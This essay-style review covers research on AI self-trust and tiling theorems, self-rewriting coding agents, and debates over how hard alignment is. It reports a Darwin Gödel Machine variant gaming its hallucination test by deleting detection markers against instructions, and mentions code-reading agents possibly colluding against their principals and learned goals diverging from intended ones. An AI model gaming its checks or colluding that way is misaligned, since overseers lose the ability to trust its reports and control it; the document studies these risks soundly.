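UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and picks green both times. UDT 1.0 evaluates each press separately, using a probability q that the other press will be green. Green is then worth 10q dollars and red is worth 5(1 − q), so red looks better whenever q is below one third. An agent that expects itself to press red will therefore press red, and get $5 instead of $10. The problem arises because the agent can tell the two occasions apart. If they looked the same, a single response would cover both and UDT 1.0 would choose green.

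### A theorem for whole policies

To state a tiling theorem, Demski and colleagues single out the actions by which an agent modifies itself. Each has a counterpart that looks the same to outside observers but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to. If the rewiring would force it to turn left at the next junction, the robot could behave the same way by pretending to solder and then choosing to turn left. Replacing every self-modification in a policy π in this way gives its effective policy, eff(π), which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

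The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes that the world is fair, meaning that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. A fair world can punish an agent for walking east, since the agent could have walked elsewhere, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. The theorem needs some assumption like this, because an unfair world could punish agents for keeping their design.

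The proof compares any policy π that includes self-modification with its effective policy, eff(π). Both produce the same outward behaviour, so by fairness they have the same expected utility. Since eff(π) contains no self-modification, π cannot be strictly better than every policy without self-modification. An agent that follows UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues were not satisfied with this result. The theorem avoids the Löbian obstacle by giving up the Vingean principle. UDT 1.1 settles every future response in one enormous calculation, so the agent has no later decision to trust, and repeating the calculation at each step gives the same answer. A powerful agent could not work like this in practice, because it would have to think about new situations as they arise.

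### Trusting choices not yet made

UDT 1.0 is more promising because it decides on one response while uncertain about the others. But the button example shows that it may have good reason to modify itself. If it expects to press red the second time, it would press green now and rewire itself to press green later too, turning $5 into $10. A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude cases like this.

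The simplest way is to assume that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's responses at least as good as its own response. The example violates this assumption, because pressing green both times is a better policy than pressing red both times, yet the agent judges a single green press worse than a red one. Under the assumption, the theorem follows almost at once. If the agent strictly preferred some self-modification, the resulting effective policy would be just as good overall, and the assumption would make the harmless lookalike just as good too. Demski and colleagues called this assumption "bold and unjustifiable". The agent trusts itself only because they assumed that it regards its decisions as good.

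Their main theorem tries to derive the trust from the agent's knowledge of how it makes decisions. Let m be a self-modifying action that is available at observation o, and let m̂ be its lookalike. Write E[x; y] for the agent's expected utility if it does x at o and y at another observation, o′. Write E[x] for its expected utility if it does x at o and the choice at o′ is left open. The "best pair" is the pair of actions x and y with the highest E[x; y], where x is not a self-modification. The theorem has five assumptions:

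- Limited Self-Modification: m changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, o′. It forces an action b there, and b is not itself a self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: doing m is worth as much as doing m̂ and then choosing b at o′ without being forced.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent may know its action at o′ only by the description "whatever the best pair contains for o′". If it then picks the best action at o, it expects at least as much utility as from the best pair spelled out in full.
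- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the response that looks best at o′ on its own is also the one in the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0. It need not know which actions this leads to.

In the following steps, x ranges over all actions that are not self-modifications.

1. E[m] = E[m̂; b], by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. E[m̂; b] is at most the highest value of E[x; b], since m̂ is one of the possible actions x.
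3. The highest value of E[x; b] is at most the value of the best pair, since b is only one possible response at o′.
4. The value of the best pair is at most the highest value of E[x; "whatever the best pair contains for o′"], by Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. This equals the highest value of E[x; "whatever looks best at o′ on its own"], by Action Coordination.
6. This equals the highest value of E[x]. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent was already certain that it would do what looks best at o′, so the condition adds nothing.

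So E[m] is at most the highest value of E[x], which means some ordinary action is at least as good as self-modification. As the Vingean principle requires, the agent can reach this conclusion without knowing what it will do at o′. It only needs to know the rule it will use to choose.

In the button example, the argument fails at step 5. The best pair is green and green, but an agent that expects to press red the first time finds red best at the second press. The argument therefore relies on Action Coordination for much of what the bolder assumption provided before, though Action Coordination is more specific about what could go wrong. An appendix proves the same conclusion from a simpler requirement, that learning the agent's response at one observation never changes its best response at another. Demski and colleagues considered the main version an improvement.

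Fine-Grained Fairness also excludes some realistic cases. For example, an agent might want to make a threat credible by rewiring itself to carry it out. If its rival can tell real rewiring from a pretence, binding itself to a response has effects that choosing the same response later does not, so the agent may do better by modifying itself.

### Knowing the value of an unknown choice

Demski and colleagues consider Faith in Joint Argmax a rather strong assumption. The agent does not need to know what it will choose later, but it must either know exactly how good that choice will be or overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

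The assumption excludes an ordinary kind of self-doubt. Suppose an agent has worked out that a certain action tomorrow would be worth $10, but it values "whatever I choose tomorrow" at only $9 because it thinks it may miscalculate and choose something else. If it can force the $10 action today at no cost, it will. An agent with limited computing power will often be in this position, but the theorem assumes that it isn't. The logical agents of 2013 could not prove that their successors' proofs were reliable, whereas the agent in this theorem has a similar assurance about its later calculations by assumption.

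The proof also places one expected value inside another, so the agent's probabilities have to cover its own calculations. The system that Christiano and his co-authors devised in 2013 might make this rigorous, but no computer can run it. The restriction to changing one response is severe. Demski and colleagues expected to weaken it considerably, though they thought some limit would remain for agents that learn. An agent never finishes seeing the consequences of a permanent modification to itself.

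Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, came out in September 2025. The earlier theorems treat self-modification as a separate class of actions whose effects are known and certain. In the new paper, any action may disrupt the agent's later computation, and the agent makes its own estimate of how likely that is. This is more realistic, since a robot can damage its circuits by walking into the rain as well as by soldering them. Demski called the paper an incremental improvement.

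### Updateless agents with limited time

Demski and colleagues wanted to replace the agent's perfect foresight with something like logical induction, a 2016 method for improving probability estimates as computation proceeds, but they faced two obstacles.

UDT relies on the agent's prior, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then. Committing to whatever looked best at that stage would be foolish. The agent should use what it works out later, at least when it loses nothing by doing so.

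A variant of counterfactual mugging shows how UDT handles the same problem for ordinary evidence. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega lets you watch some practice tosses first. If, after tails, Omega considers only what you would have done after the practice tosses you actually saw, you should use them to estimate the chance of heads and pay if it is below 10/11. At 10/11, the expected loss of $10 × 10/11 equals the expected gain of $100 × 1/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should pay regardless of what you saw. UDT therefore takes new information into account only when Omega's reasoning does. Demski and colleagues wanted the same behaviour for information that comes from thinking, but did not yet know how to get it.

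It is also unclear what counts as an observation for an agent that learns by thinking. The natural choice is the agent's full set of current beliefs, but a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences on any given day, and a sentence listing all those prices would be longer than any sentence that has a price. The agent therefore has no probability for its own state of belief. In unpublished work, Eisenstat proposed adding rules for sentences too long to have prices. Demski and colleagues conjectured that these and a few further rules would yield a better tiling theorem, but did not prove one.

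*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a manuscript by another author, attempts to fill part of the gap. It is posted on a personal website with no name or date, but it cites Demski's paper of September 2025. It first lets step 4 of the argument fail by a small amount ε. The other steps don't enlarge this error, so the agent's preference for any self-modification is at most ε.

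The manuscript then argues that the error shrinks as the agent learns. It uses a kind of agent that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer described in 2023. Such an agent repeatedly faces similar decisions and tests hypotheses, each pairing a recommended action with a promised reward. Over many rounds, its average reward comes to match the reward promised by the best reliable hypothesis. The average error in step 4 then tends to zero, and the manuscript argues that the same is true of the other steps.

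This argument initially depends on the agent's choice at one observation carrying no information about its choice at the other. In the manuscript's example of what can go wrong, action A is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the agent's choice at the other observation, while action B is worth 0.8 or 0.1. A is better in both cases. But if choosing A tends to go with the bad case and choosing B with the good one, the agent will value A at 0.2 and B at 0.8.

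The manuscript gives two ways to drop this condition. In the first, the agent checks that its usual choice is best whatever it does at the other observation. The result then covers only situations that pass this check, which may exclude the best one. In the second, the agent commits to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely, so it learns the value of each combination directly. It can then learn the value of a self-modification without carrying it out, because Fine-Grained Fairness equates each self-modification with a combination of ordinary actions.

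Even if every step is correct, a guarantee about averages is weak protection here. An agent could strongly prefer to rewrite itself in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the average would still tend to zero. Rare lapses do little harm in most repeated decisions, but one bad rewrite could change everything after it. The manuscript also assumes the modified agent keeps the same inductor, so both versions share one set of probabilities. It lists as an open problem the case of a successor with its own inductor, which is the situation of an AI that builds another AI.

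### From self-trust to trust in another reasoner

By 2026, Demski had moved to a question much like this open problem. MATS's *Abram Demski* describes the research for applicants to an AI safety mentoring programme. Demski had long looked for decision procedures that are trustworthy in the widest possible range of problems, and in particular for a way to combine UDT with learning. Demski gave these questions lower priority in order to model something closer to what happens at the leading AI companies. The new model contains two logical inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other representing the progress of AI. Demski asks when the first should trust the second.

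An apparently older version of the MATS page *Abram Demski* starts from the simpler case of an agent that trusts itself. It ranks familiarity with UDT above familiarity with logical induction. In the newer version, agents update in the ordinary way on what they learn. UDT fits the new question poorly because it needs a prior. In early 2026 Demski acknowledged this as a real drawback, particularly when people and an AI may not describe the world with the same concepts.

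The change makes the problem harder in one respect, because the self-trust theorem for logical induction compares one inductor's prices on two different days. A second inductor may have started from other beliefs and learned from other evidence, so the theorem does not justify deferring to it. But people who use AI face this same problem when they have to decide whether to rely on conclusions they could not have reached themselves and cannot fully check.

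The programme remains small and depends on new ideas as well as proofs. In the discussion of the 2024 call, a reader asked whether philosophy or mathematics was the bottleneck. The answer was that several subgoals could be treated as mathematical problems, but new tiling theorems would require new ideas. Commenting on the AI Alignment Forum as abramdemski, Demski wrote that AI could be useful for work on tiling if it were less likely to make up false proofs. OpenAI's o1 was new then, and Demski considered the available models worse than useless for this work because they tended to produce answers that looked good at the expense of correctness. Models have since become far better at proving theorems, so this judgment is out of date, but the usefulness of a correct proof still depends on the assumptions someone chose for it.

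### Self-modifying agents that rely on tests

While theorists looked for conditions under which an agent could trust a rewritten version of itself, other researchers built agents that rewrite themselves and measured the results. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which changes its code only after proving that the change is useful. Zhang and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice for most changes, so they used benchmark tests instead.

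Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. Only the program changes, not the language model. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent looks at records of tasks it failed, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Weaker versions stay too, because they sometimes lead to better ones.

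After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects, rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The gains came from the agents' changes to their own code, not from a better language model. The agents made changes such as giving themselves better editing tools and producing several solutions to choose from. Newer language models have since passed these scores.

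*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), by Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, found that the highest-scoring agents often did not have the best-performing descendants. Their system therefore estimates an agent's potential from the combined results of all its descendants so far, and uses this estimate to choose which agent to modify next. They show that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to reproduce the choices of Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine.

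On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, their best agent solved 56.7 percent, compared with 53.3 percent for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the search took less than half the processor time. An agent they developed with the small model GPT-5-mini solved 61.4 percent of the full set of 500 tasks. With the larger GPT-5, it matched the best officially checked results of human-designed agents on another version of the benchmark.

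The Huxley-Gödel Machine comes close to the original tiling question because it rates an agent by its whole line of successors. But it answers the question by building and testing those successors. This works because a failed version wastes only some computing time, and because the agents cannot change the part of the system that runs the tests and keeps the archive. Both systems therefore have the fixed top level that the reader of Demski's call had in mind, and no agent ever has to approve a new evaluator for its successors.

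The tests can also reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its language model from falsely claiming to have used tools. They detected such claims with special markers in the agent's records. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The researchers noticed because they could read the code and knew what the test was meant to measure.

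## What the outcome does and does not show about the difficulty of alignment

Researchers worked on self-trust for more than ten years without producing a theory that anyone can apply to a real AI system. One could take this as evidence that aligning superintelligence is beyond present-day researchers. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Able people worked on self-trust for years.
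2. They produced no theory that is usable for real systems.
3. A safe self-improving AI needs such a theory.
4. So technical work is unlikely to make superintelligence safe in time.

The people who come closest to arguing this way generalise from alignment research as a whole and do not mention Löb's theorem. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a July 2026 discussion about what mathematicians should do now that AI can prove career-making theorems, TsviBT guessed that even three times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades would not come close to a solution. TsviBT had been away from the field for a couple of years. Another commenter wrote that the people now in the field do not seem capable of making progress, and that humanity should halt AGI research and work on making people more intelligent.

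MIRI made its own case in its 2024 forecast by comparing what the whole field had learned with how soon AGI might arrive. That comparison did not involve self-trust, so one could accept all three premises and reject the forecast, or the reverse.

### How much work went into self-trust

About twenty people wrote the papers and posts on self-trust from 2012 to 2025, and most of them wrote only one or two. Nobody recorded their hours, but a rough estimate is 17 person-years, assuming that six people spent half their time on the subject from 2013 to 2016 and fifteen others spent four months each. The true figure could easily be half or twice that.

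We can estimate how much to infer from 17 person-years without a solution by assuming that each person-year has the same small chance of producing one.

| Average effort needed for a solution | Chance that 17 person-years produce none |
|---|---|
| 10 person-years | 18% |
| 100 person-years | 84% |
| 1,000 person-years | 98% |
| 10,000 person-years | 99.8% |

The lack of a solution is good evidence that the problem does not belong in the top row, but it hardly distinguishes between the other three rows. Someone who began with even odds between 100 and 10,000 person-years would now give 10,000 a probability of only about 54 percent.

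This model is too simple, because a group that has run out of ideas gains little from another year of work. But in that case, its failure is partly evidence about its ideas. Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Bárász and Christiano worked on both the early tiling results and the probabilistic "loophole", and many later researchers learned the subject from them or their colleagues. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update made the same complaint about the whole field, guessing that only 10 to 20 people had formed original approaches to alignment. Many of those people shared the same basic concepts.

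Today's efforts are much larger. In June 2026, researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus launched Resolution, a nonprofit that combines alignment theory with experiments. It hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. With 40 people, it would do 17 person-years of work in about five months. The grant described in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* is almost a hundred times MIRI's total spending in 2015, although $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for the first round of its Alignment Project and announced 60 grants.

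Very little of this money is for self-trust. *AI for agent foundations etc*, a discussion from early 2026, quotes a survey that names eight people active in agent foundations, including Demski and Eisenstat. Later that year, Resolution hired Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant, Kaarel Hänni and Jeremy Gillen as a team. They are working on a theory of concepts, better foundations for game theory, and a project on trust and legitimacy. Gillen says in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that this last project continues Demski's work.

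Adding more researchers might not help. TsviBT doubted that anyone can direct newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter, because few people are willing to live with unresolved questions for years and keep revising their basic ideas. A commenter under MIRI's update was more hopeful, and thought that before giving up, the field should try training people for about as long as students routinely spend on a bachelor's and a master's degree, which is five or six years. There is little evidence for either view. In the July 2026 discussion, someone asked whether MIRI's early attempts to attract mathematicians with neat puzzles had led to useful work or won anyone over, and got no clear answer.

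The first premise is true, since able people did work on self-trust for years. But it supports less than it seems to, because the group was small and had a common outlook, and for much of that time most of its members were also working on something else.

### What the research produced instead

The most surprising by-product concerns cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026), a survey meant to attract mathematicians to the field, describes several computer programs that cooperate when the players can read each other's source code before choosing.

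The simplest program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects against a program that behaves identically but has one extra space in its code. FairBot is more flexible and cooperates if it can find a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it. Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other.

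Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". We can use φ to test the first impression that each FairBot must wait for a proof about the other.

1. If PA proves φ, each FairBot will eventually find that proof and cooperate, so φ is true.
2. PA can verify this from the two programs' code, so PA ⊢ □φ → φ.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

Löb's theorem prevents A1 from trusting A0, but it also guarantees that two FairBots cooperate. A1 needs □φ → φ for claims such as "this action achieves the goal", and proving such a claim doesn't make it true. FairBot acts on the proof it finds, so in its case the proof does make φ true. FairBot also can't be exploited as long as PA proves only true statements about the programs, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will.

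The original FairBot may search forever for a proof. Critch devised a version that considers only proofs up to some length k, and showed that two copies cooperate if k is large enough. Levine lists the required size of k as an open problem, since the result has little practical use if cooperation takes more computation than is available. Duclaux and colleagues have since formalized the theory in the proof-checking language Lean, with software that writes the cooperation proofs for given pairs of programs. Payor's lemma may extend this kind of cooperation to programs that are uncertain about each other.

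Some rival methods don't use Löb's theorem. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied programs that run the opponent's code and respond to what it does. Each program occasionally acts without running a simulation, which keeps two of them from simulating each other forever. Supporters consider this more robust than searching for proofs. Levine warns that AI agents able to read each other's code might collude against the people they work for in ways those people could not detect.

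None of this weakens the second premise much. A modern AI system consists mainly of a neural network with billions of learned numbers, and even its makers often can't explain how it reaches a decision, let alone prove in PA what it will do. Logical induction is far too slow to run. The most widely applicable products of MIRI's broader tradition are concepts. Gillen's list of them includes corrigibility and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how training can produce a system with goals of its own. Researchers can look for these properties in real systems, but the concepts draw little on Löb's theorem and don't provide a way to build an AI that can trust its successor.

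A commenter in the July 2026 discussion explained the lack of progress differently. The commenter argued that programs are so varied that most questions about them are intractable, and that mathematicians get results only where there is more structure. Agent foundations has involved proofs about programs since the tiling work. If the commenter is right, the field chose an especially intractable subject, and its failure is weak evidence about the rest of alignment. But as Fallenstein told Steinhardt in 2013, the Löbian obstacle arises even when A1 knows exactly how A0 works.

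The same commenter's other complaint, that many of the problems are ill-defined, fits the later work better. Decision theories often have to consider what would happen if a program gave a different output from the one it actually gives. If mathematics fixes the program's output, this means asking what would follow from a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary logic, everything follows from a falsehood, which is not a useful answer, and nobody has a satisfactory list of the properties a better answer should have.

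### Does a safe AI need a theory of self-trust?

The reader of Demski's 2024 call for collaborators in effect rejected the third premise by preferring AIs with a fixed top level. In current deep learning, engineers write the training algorithm, and it stays the same while the network learns. A network can become very capable without anyone, including the network, rewriting that algorithm. The reader thought that a theory of unlimited self-improvement made the problem a good deal harder.

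The reply, apparently Demski's, was that this underestimates what may happen inside the network. Unlike the training algorithm, the algorithm that the network learns is neither fixed nor known, and nobody can yet rule out that it contains something like an agent with its own preferences about self-improvement. In an experiment that Levine describes, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still went right, which shows on a small scale how a learned goal can differ from the intended one. A more capable system with an unintended goal might try to build a successor, and keeping the training algorithm fixed would not prevent it from doing so.

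The reader answered that a good enough argument about the whole system would also show that any such inner agents were too limited to begin improving themselves. This is reasonable, but it assumes that such an argument can be found, which is the hard part. The reader also thought that controlling what goals a system learns was very hard, and doubted that people could work out how to do it within two decades. On this view, even if a theory of self-trust is unnecessary, there is plenty of reason for pessimism because people understand so little about learned goals. The history of the Löbian obstacle would have no bearing on that pessimism.

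Resolution, for example, plans ambitious theoretical work that does not start from self-trust. One aim is to prove asymptotic guarantees, which would show that a training procedure reaches a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour given enough time and data. One procedure of interest is debate, in which AI systems argue about a question so that a judge can see the flaws in each side's case. Resolution aims to prove these guarantees for training processes that satisfy certain assumptions, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. It does not expect to prove them for actual neural networks.

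The reply to the reader warned against reasoning from what a learning system converges to, because any interesting system would take too long to get there. That objection applies here too. Resolution recognises that debate would be useless if practical training could never reach its safe outcomes. Asymptotic guarantees may thus have the same weakness as logical induction, whose self-trust also holds only in the limit.

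Demski also supports the third premise by arguing that an AI with no good reason to trust itself might have a motive to change itself, and that the change might remove whatever made it safe. Many other safety arguments would then depend on some kind of self-trust. But such an AI might not have this motive, since people have no proof that their own judgement is sound and most of them do not try to replace it. An AI might also lack the opportunity to change itself.

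The premise is more convincing in a narrower form. If an AI is free to design its successors and is so capable that nobody can check the designs, somebody needs a good reason to expect the successors to be safe. That reason could come from the AI's own reasoning, a human theory of how training shapes goals, or restrictions on which designs the AI may use. Tiling researchers mainly explored the first option.

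### Impossible, hard, or too slow

Löb's theorem rules out only a blanket kind of self-trust, for reasoners that accept nothing without proof. It does not show that alignment is impossible. Fallenstein's κ and logical induction do not solve alignment, but they show that other useful forms of trust are compatible with the theorem.

The theorem also applies whatever an agent's goals are. An AI whose goal was to cover the world in smiling faces would have as much trouble proving that its successor would pursue that goal as a benevolent AI would have with its own. If the obstacle prevented self-improvement, it would hold back dangerous AIs along with safe ones. It is a particular problem for safety only because careful designers, unlike reckless ones, insist on a guarantee that the successor will pursue the same goal.

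An impossibility result about alignment would have to define alignment precisely and then show that no useful system can have it. The survey quoted in *AI for agent foundations etc* lists impossibility results among the goals of agent foundations. So far, this line of research has shown that particular designs fail, such as the endless sequence of systems in which each trusts the next unconditionally.

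Whether alignment is possible but hard is a separate question, and people at MIRI disagreed about it. A commenter who defended MIRI's 2024 update pointed out that Soares, unlike Yudkowsky, had not flatly called alignment extremely difficult, and that some of their colleagues were much more optimistic than Soares. Another commenter, who had been arguing with MIRI since 2011, complained back then that MIRI was overconfident about solving both AI and alignment quickly. In 2024, this commenter thought MIRI was probably overconfident again, this time about how hard alignment was, and doubted that anyone could be so certain so far in advance.

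The same commenter nevertheless supported something like a pause in AI development. They thought that a 50 percent chance of disaster from failed alignment, and a similar chance even if alignment succeeded, was more than enough to justify one. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that humanity would probably die even if alignment turned out to be fairly easy. It objects to the plan to have AI solve alignment on the grounds that the problem's difficulty is unknown, that nobody has tried the method before, and that everyone dies if it fails. Assuming that alignment is easy removes only the first objection. Someone can therefore expect disaster without drawing any conclusion from the failure of a particular theory.

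Whether alignment research is too slow depends on when superintelligence arrives as well as on how hard the problem is. A theory that will take thirty years is too slow if superintelligence arrives in ten, but not if governments delay it for fifty. Gillen, whose team is carrying on the research, writes in his announcement that the team's work, like most work on AI safety, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally a higher priority. But the team sees value in building up the knowledge that alignment will eventually require.

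The comparison with physics before relativity is an argument against concluding that progress is too slow because it has been slow so far. The commenter who made it pointed out that Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had many of the key ideas of special relativity, but never took the last step, even after Einstein had published it, because they would not give up their notions of space and time. The commenter also argued that such work tends to look like one person doing something odd until the result appears, so outsiders have little warning of success. The commenter's other examples were Newton's work on gravity and Darwin's *Origin of Species*.

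Something similar happened on a small scale in the research on self-trust. Progress in 2016 went well beyond what Soares had predicted, largely because researchers had stopped requiring certainty. They had treated that requirement as a convenient simplification, but it had caused much of the trouble.

The analogy is weak as a forecast, though. Newton, Darwin and Einstein come to mind because they succeeded, and a fair comparison would include all the problems on which able people made no headway for centuries. Physicists also had experiments that kept contradicting their theories. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the ether in 1887, which showed physicists that something was wrong with the accepted picture. Even with that clue, Einstein did not publish special relativity for another 18 years, twice the median time that MIRI's researchers expected to have before AGI. No comparable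 experiment exists for a theory of how a superintelligence would judge its successors.

### What AI mathematicians change

MIRI made its 2024 forecast before AI could do research-level mathematics. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told the magazine that such models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". AI systems have since proved theorems that are considerably more famous.

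In late 2024, *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* had urged researchers to prepare for this moment by agreeing on formal definitions for the quantities they care about and by each listing 100 to 1,000 questions, so that nobody would waste a week or two deciding what to ask when a powerful prover arrived. Levine has since opened a public collection of problems for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of its open problems while Levine was writing the survey.

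Resolution is the largest bet on this kind of work. Its founders believe theory makes research easier to automate, because a proof lets people tell real progress from apparent progress in a way that experiments alone do not. Gillen's team joined partly to find out whether AI could speed up the team's research, though Gillen was unsure how much it would help. He also worried that work on automating research might make AI more capable, leaving less time for alignment work.

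An AI prover could now work on parts of the research on self-trust. Levine asks how much longer the shortest proof of φ can be than the shortest proof of □φ → φ, a precise question with a definite answer. An AI could also check the step in Eisenstat's theorem that the 2018 write-up left unverified, or look for errors in the manuscript meant to weaken Demski's assumptions. A few years ago, each of these tasks might have taken a specialist months.

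Much of the difficulty was in finding the right thing to prove. A good prover could quickly have found that the simpler sequence before Herreshoff's descending sequence was inconsistent. But Herreshoff's sequence is consistent if ZF is, so using a prover to check its consistency would not have revealed its flaw. The flaw was discovered because somebody thought of the procrastination paradox. Similarly, an AI can check that the conclusion of Demski's theorem follows from Faith in Joint Argmax, but someone still has to decide whether a real agent could satisfy that assumption.

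Mathematicians often say that choosing the right definitions is the harder part of their work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis writes that he became known for solving a classical problem, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, but that the solution depended on a definition from his earlier, less celebrated manuscript. He calls the David who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the David who wrote the definition, whom he considers a much better mathematician. Resolution's founders likewise suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and write that AI does not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers.

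The evidence on how well AI does this part is thinner and goes out of date quickly. In early 2026, a researcher reported in *AI for agent foundations etc* that a colleague tried to hand work to language models about once a day. The models were good at finding known facts and could sometimes combine a few of them into a dense proof, but they were almost always useless for anything new. In August, Schneier wrote in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI had not yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. Both judgments came before that autumn's results, and models that can prove much harder theorems may also have become better at inventing concepts.

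Suppose a theory of self-trust would take people ten years, including four years spent on proofs. If AI made every proof instant, the theory would still take six years. In practice, the saving could be larger, because people often learn what is wrong with a definition by working out its consequences. A researcher who can test twenty definitions in a week will probably find a good one sooner than one who spends a month on each.

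Fast results are of little use if nobody can tell which ones to believe. Levine describes an imaginary AI tool that gives a mathematician a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the one intended. In pure mathematics, someone will probably notice. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated alignment research could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading assessments of an AI's safety, even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. Resolution cites this paper in its launch announcement and says it is not confident that automation will work in time.

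AI may therefore speed up alignment research with measurable results before it speeds up theory of this sort, because no benchmark measures whether a definition of trust is the right one. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, such as deception, and the agents could measure each attempt against a benchmark. In the deception case, the best method they found did better on safety benchmarks than ideas from experienced researchers, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

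Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that the same shortage of clear tests also slows research on making AI more capable. Companies therefore have strong commercial reasons to find ways to evaluate such work, and alignment researchers could use the same methods. Carlsmith finds this only partly reassuring, because AI might become good at science in general only after it has begun to improve itself rapidly, when much of the time for alignment research would be gone. AI mathematicians are speeding up the theory, but the same models are also bringing the deadline closer, so their effect on MIRI's forecast depends on which effect is larger.
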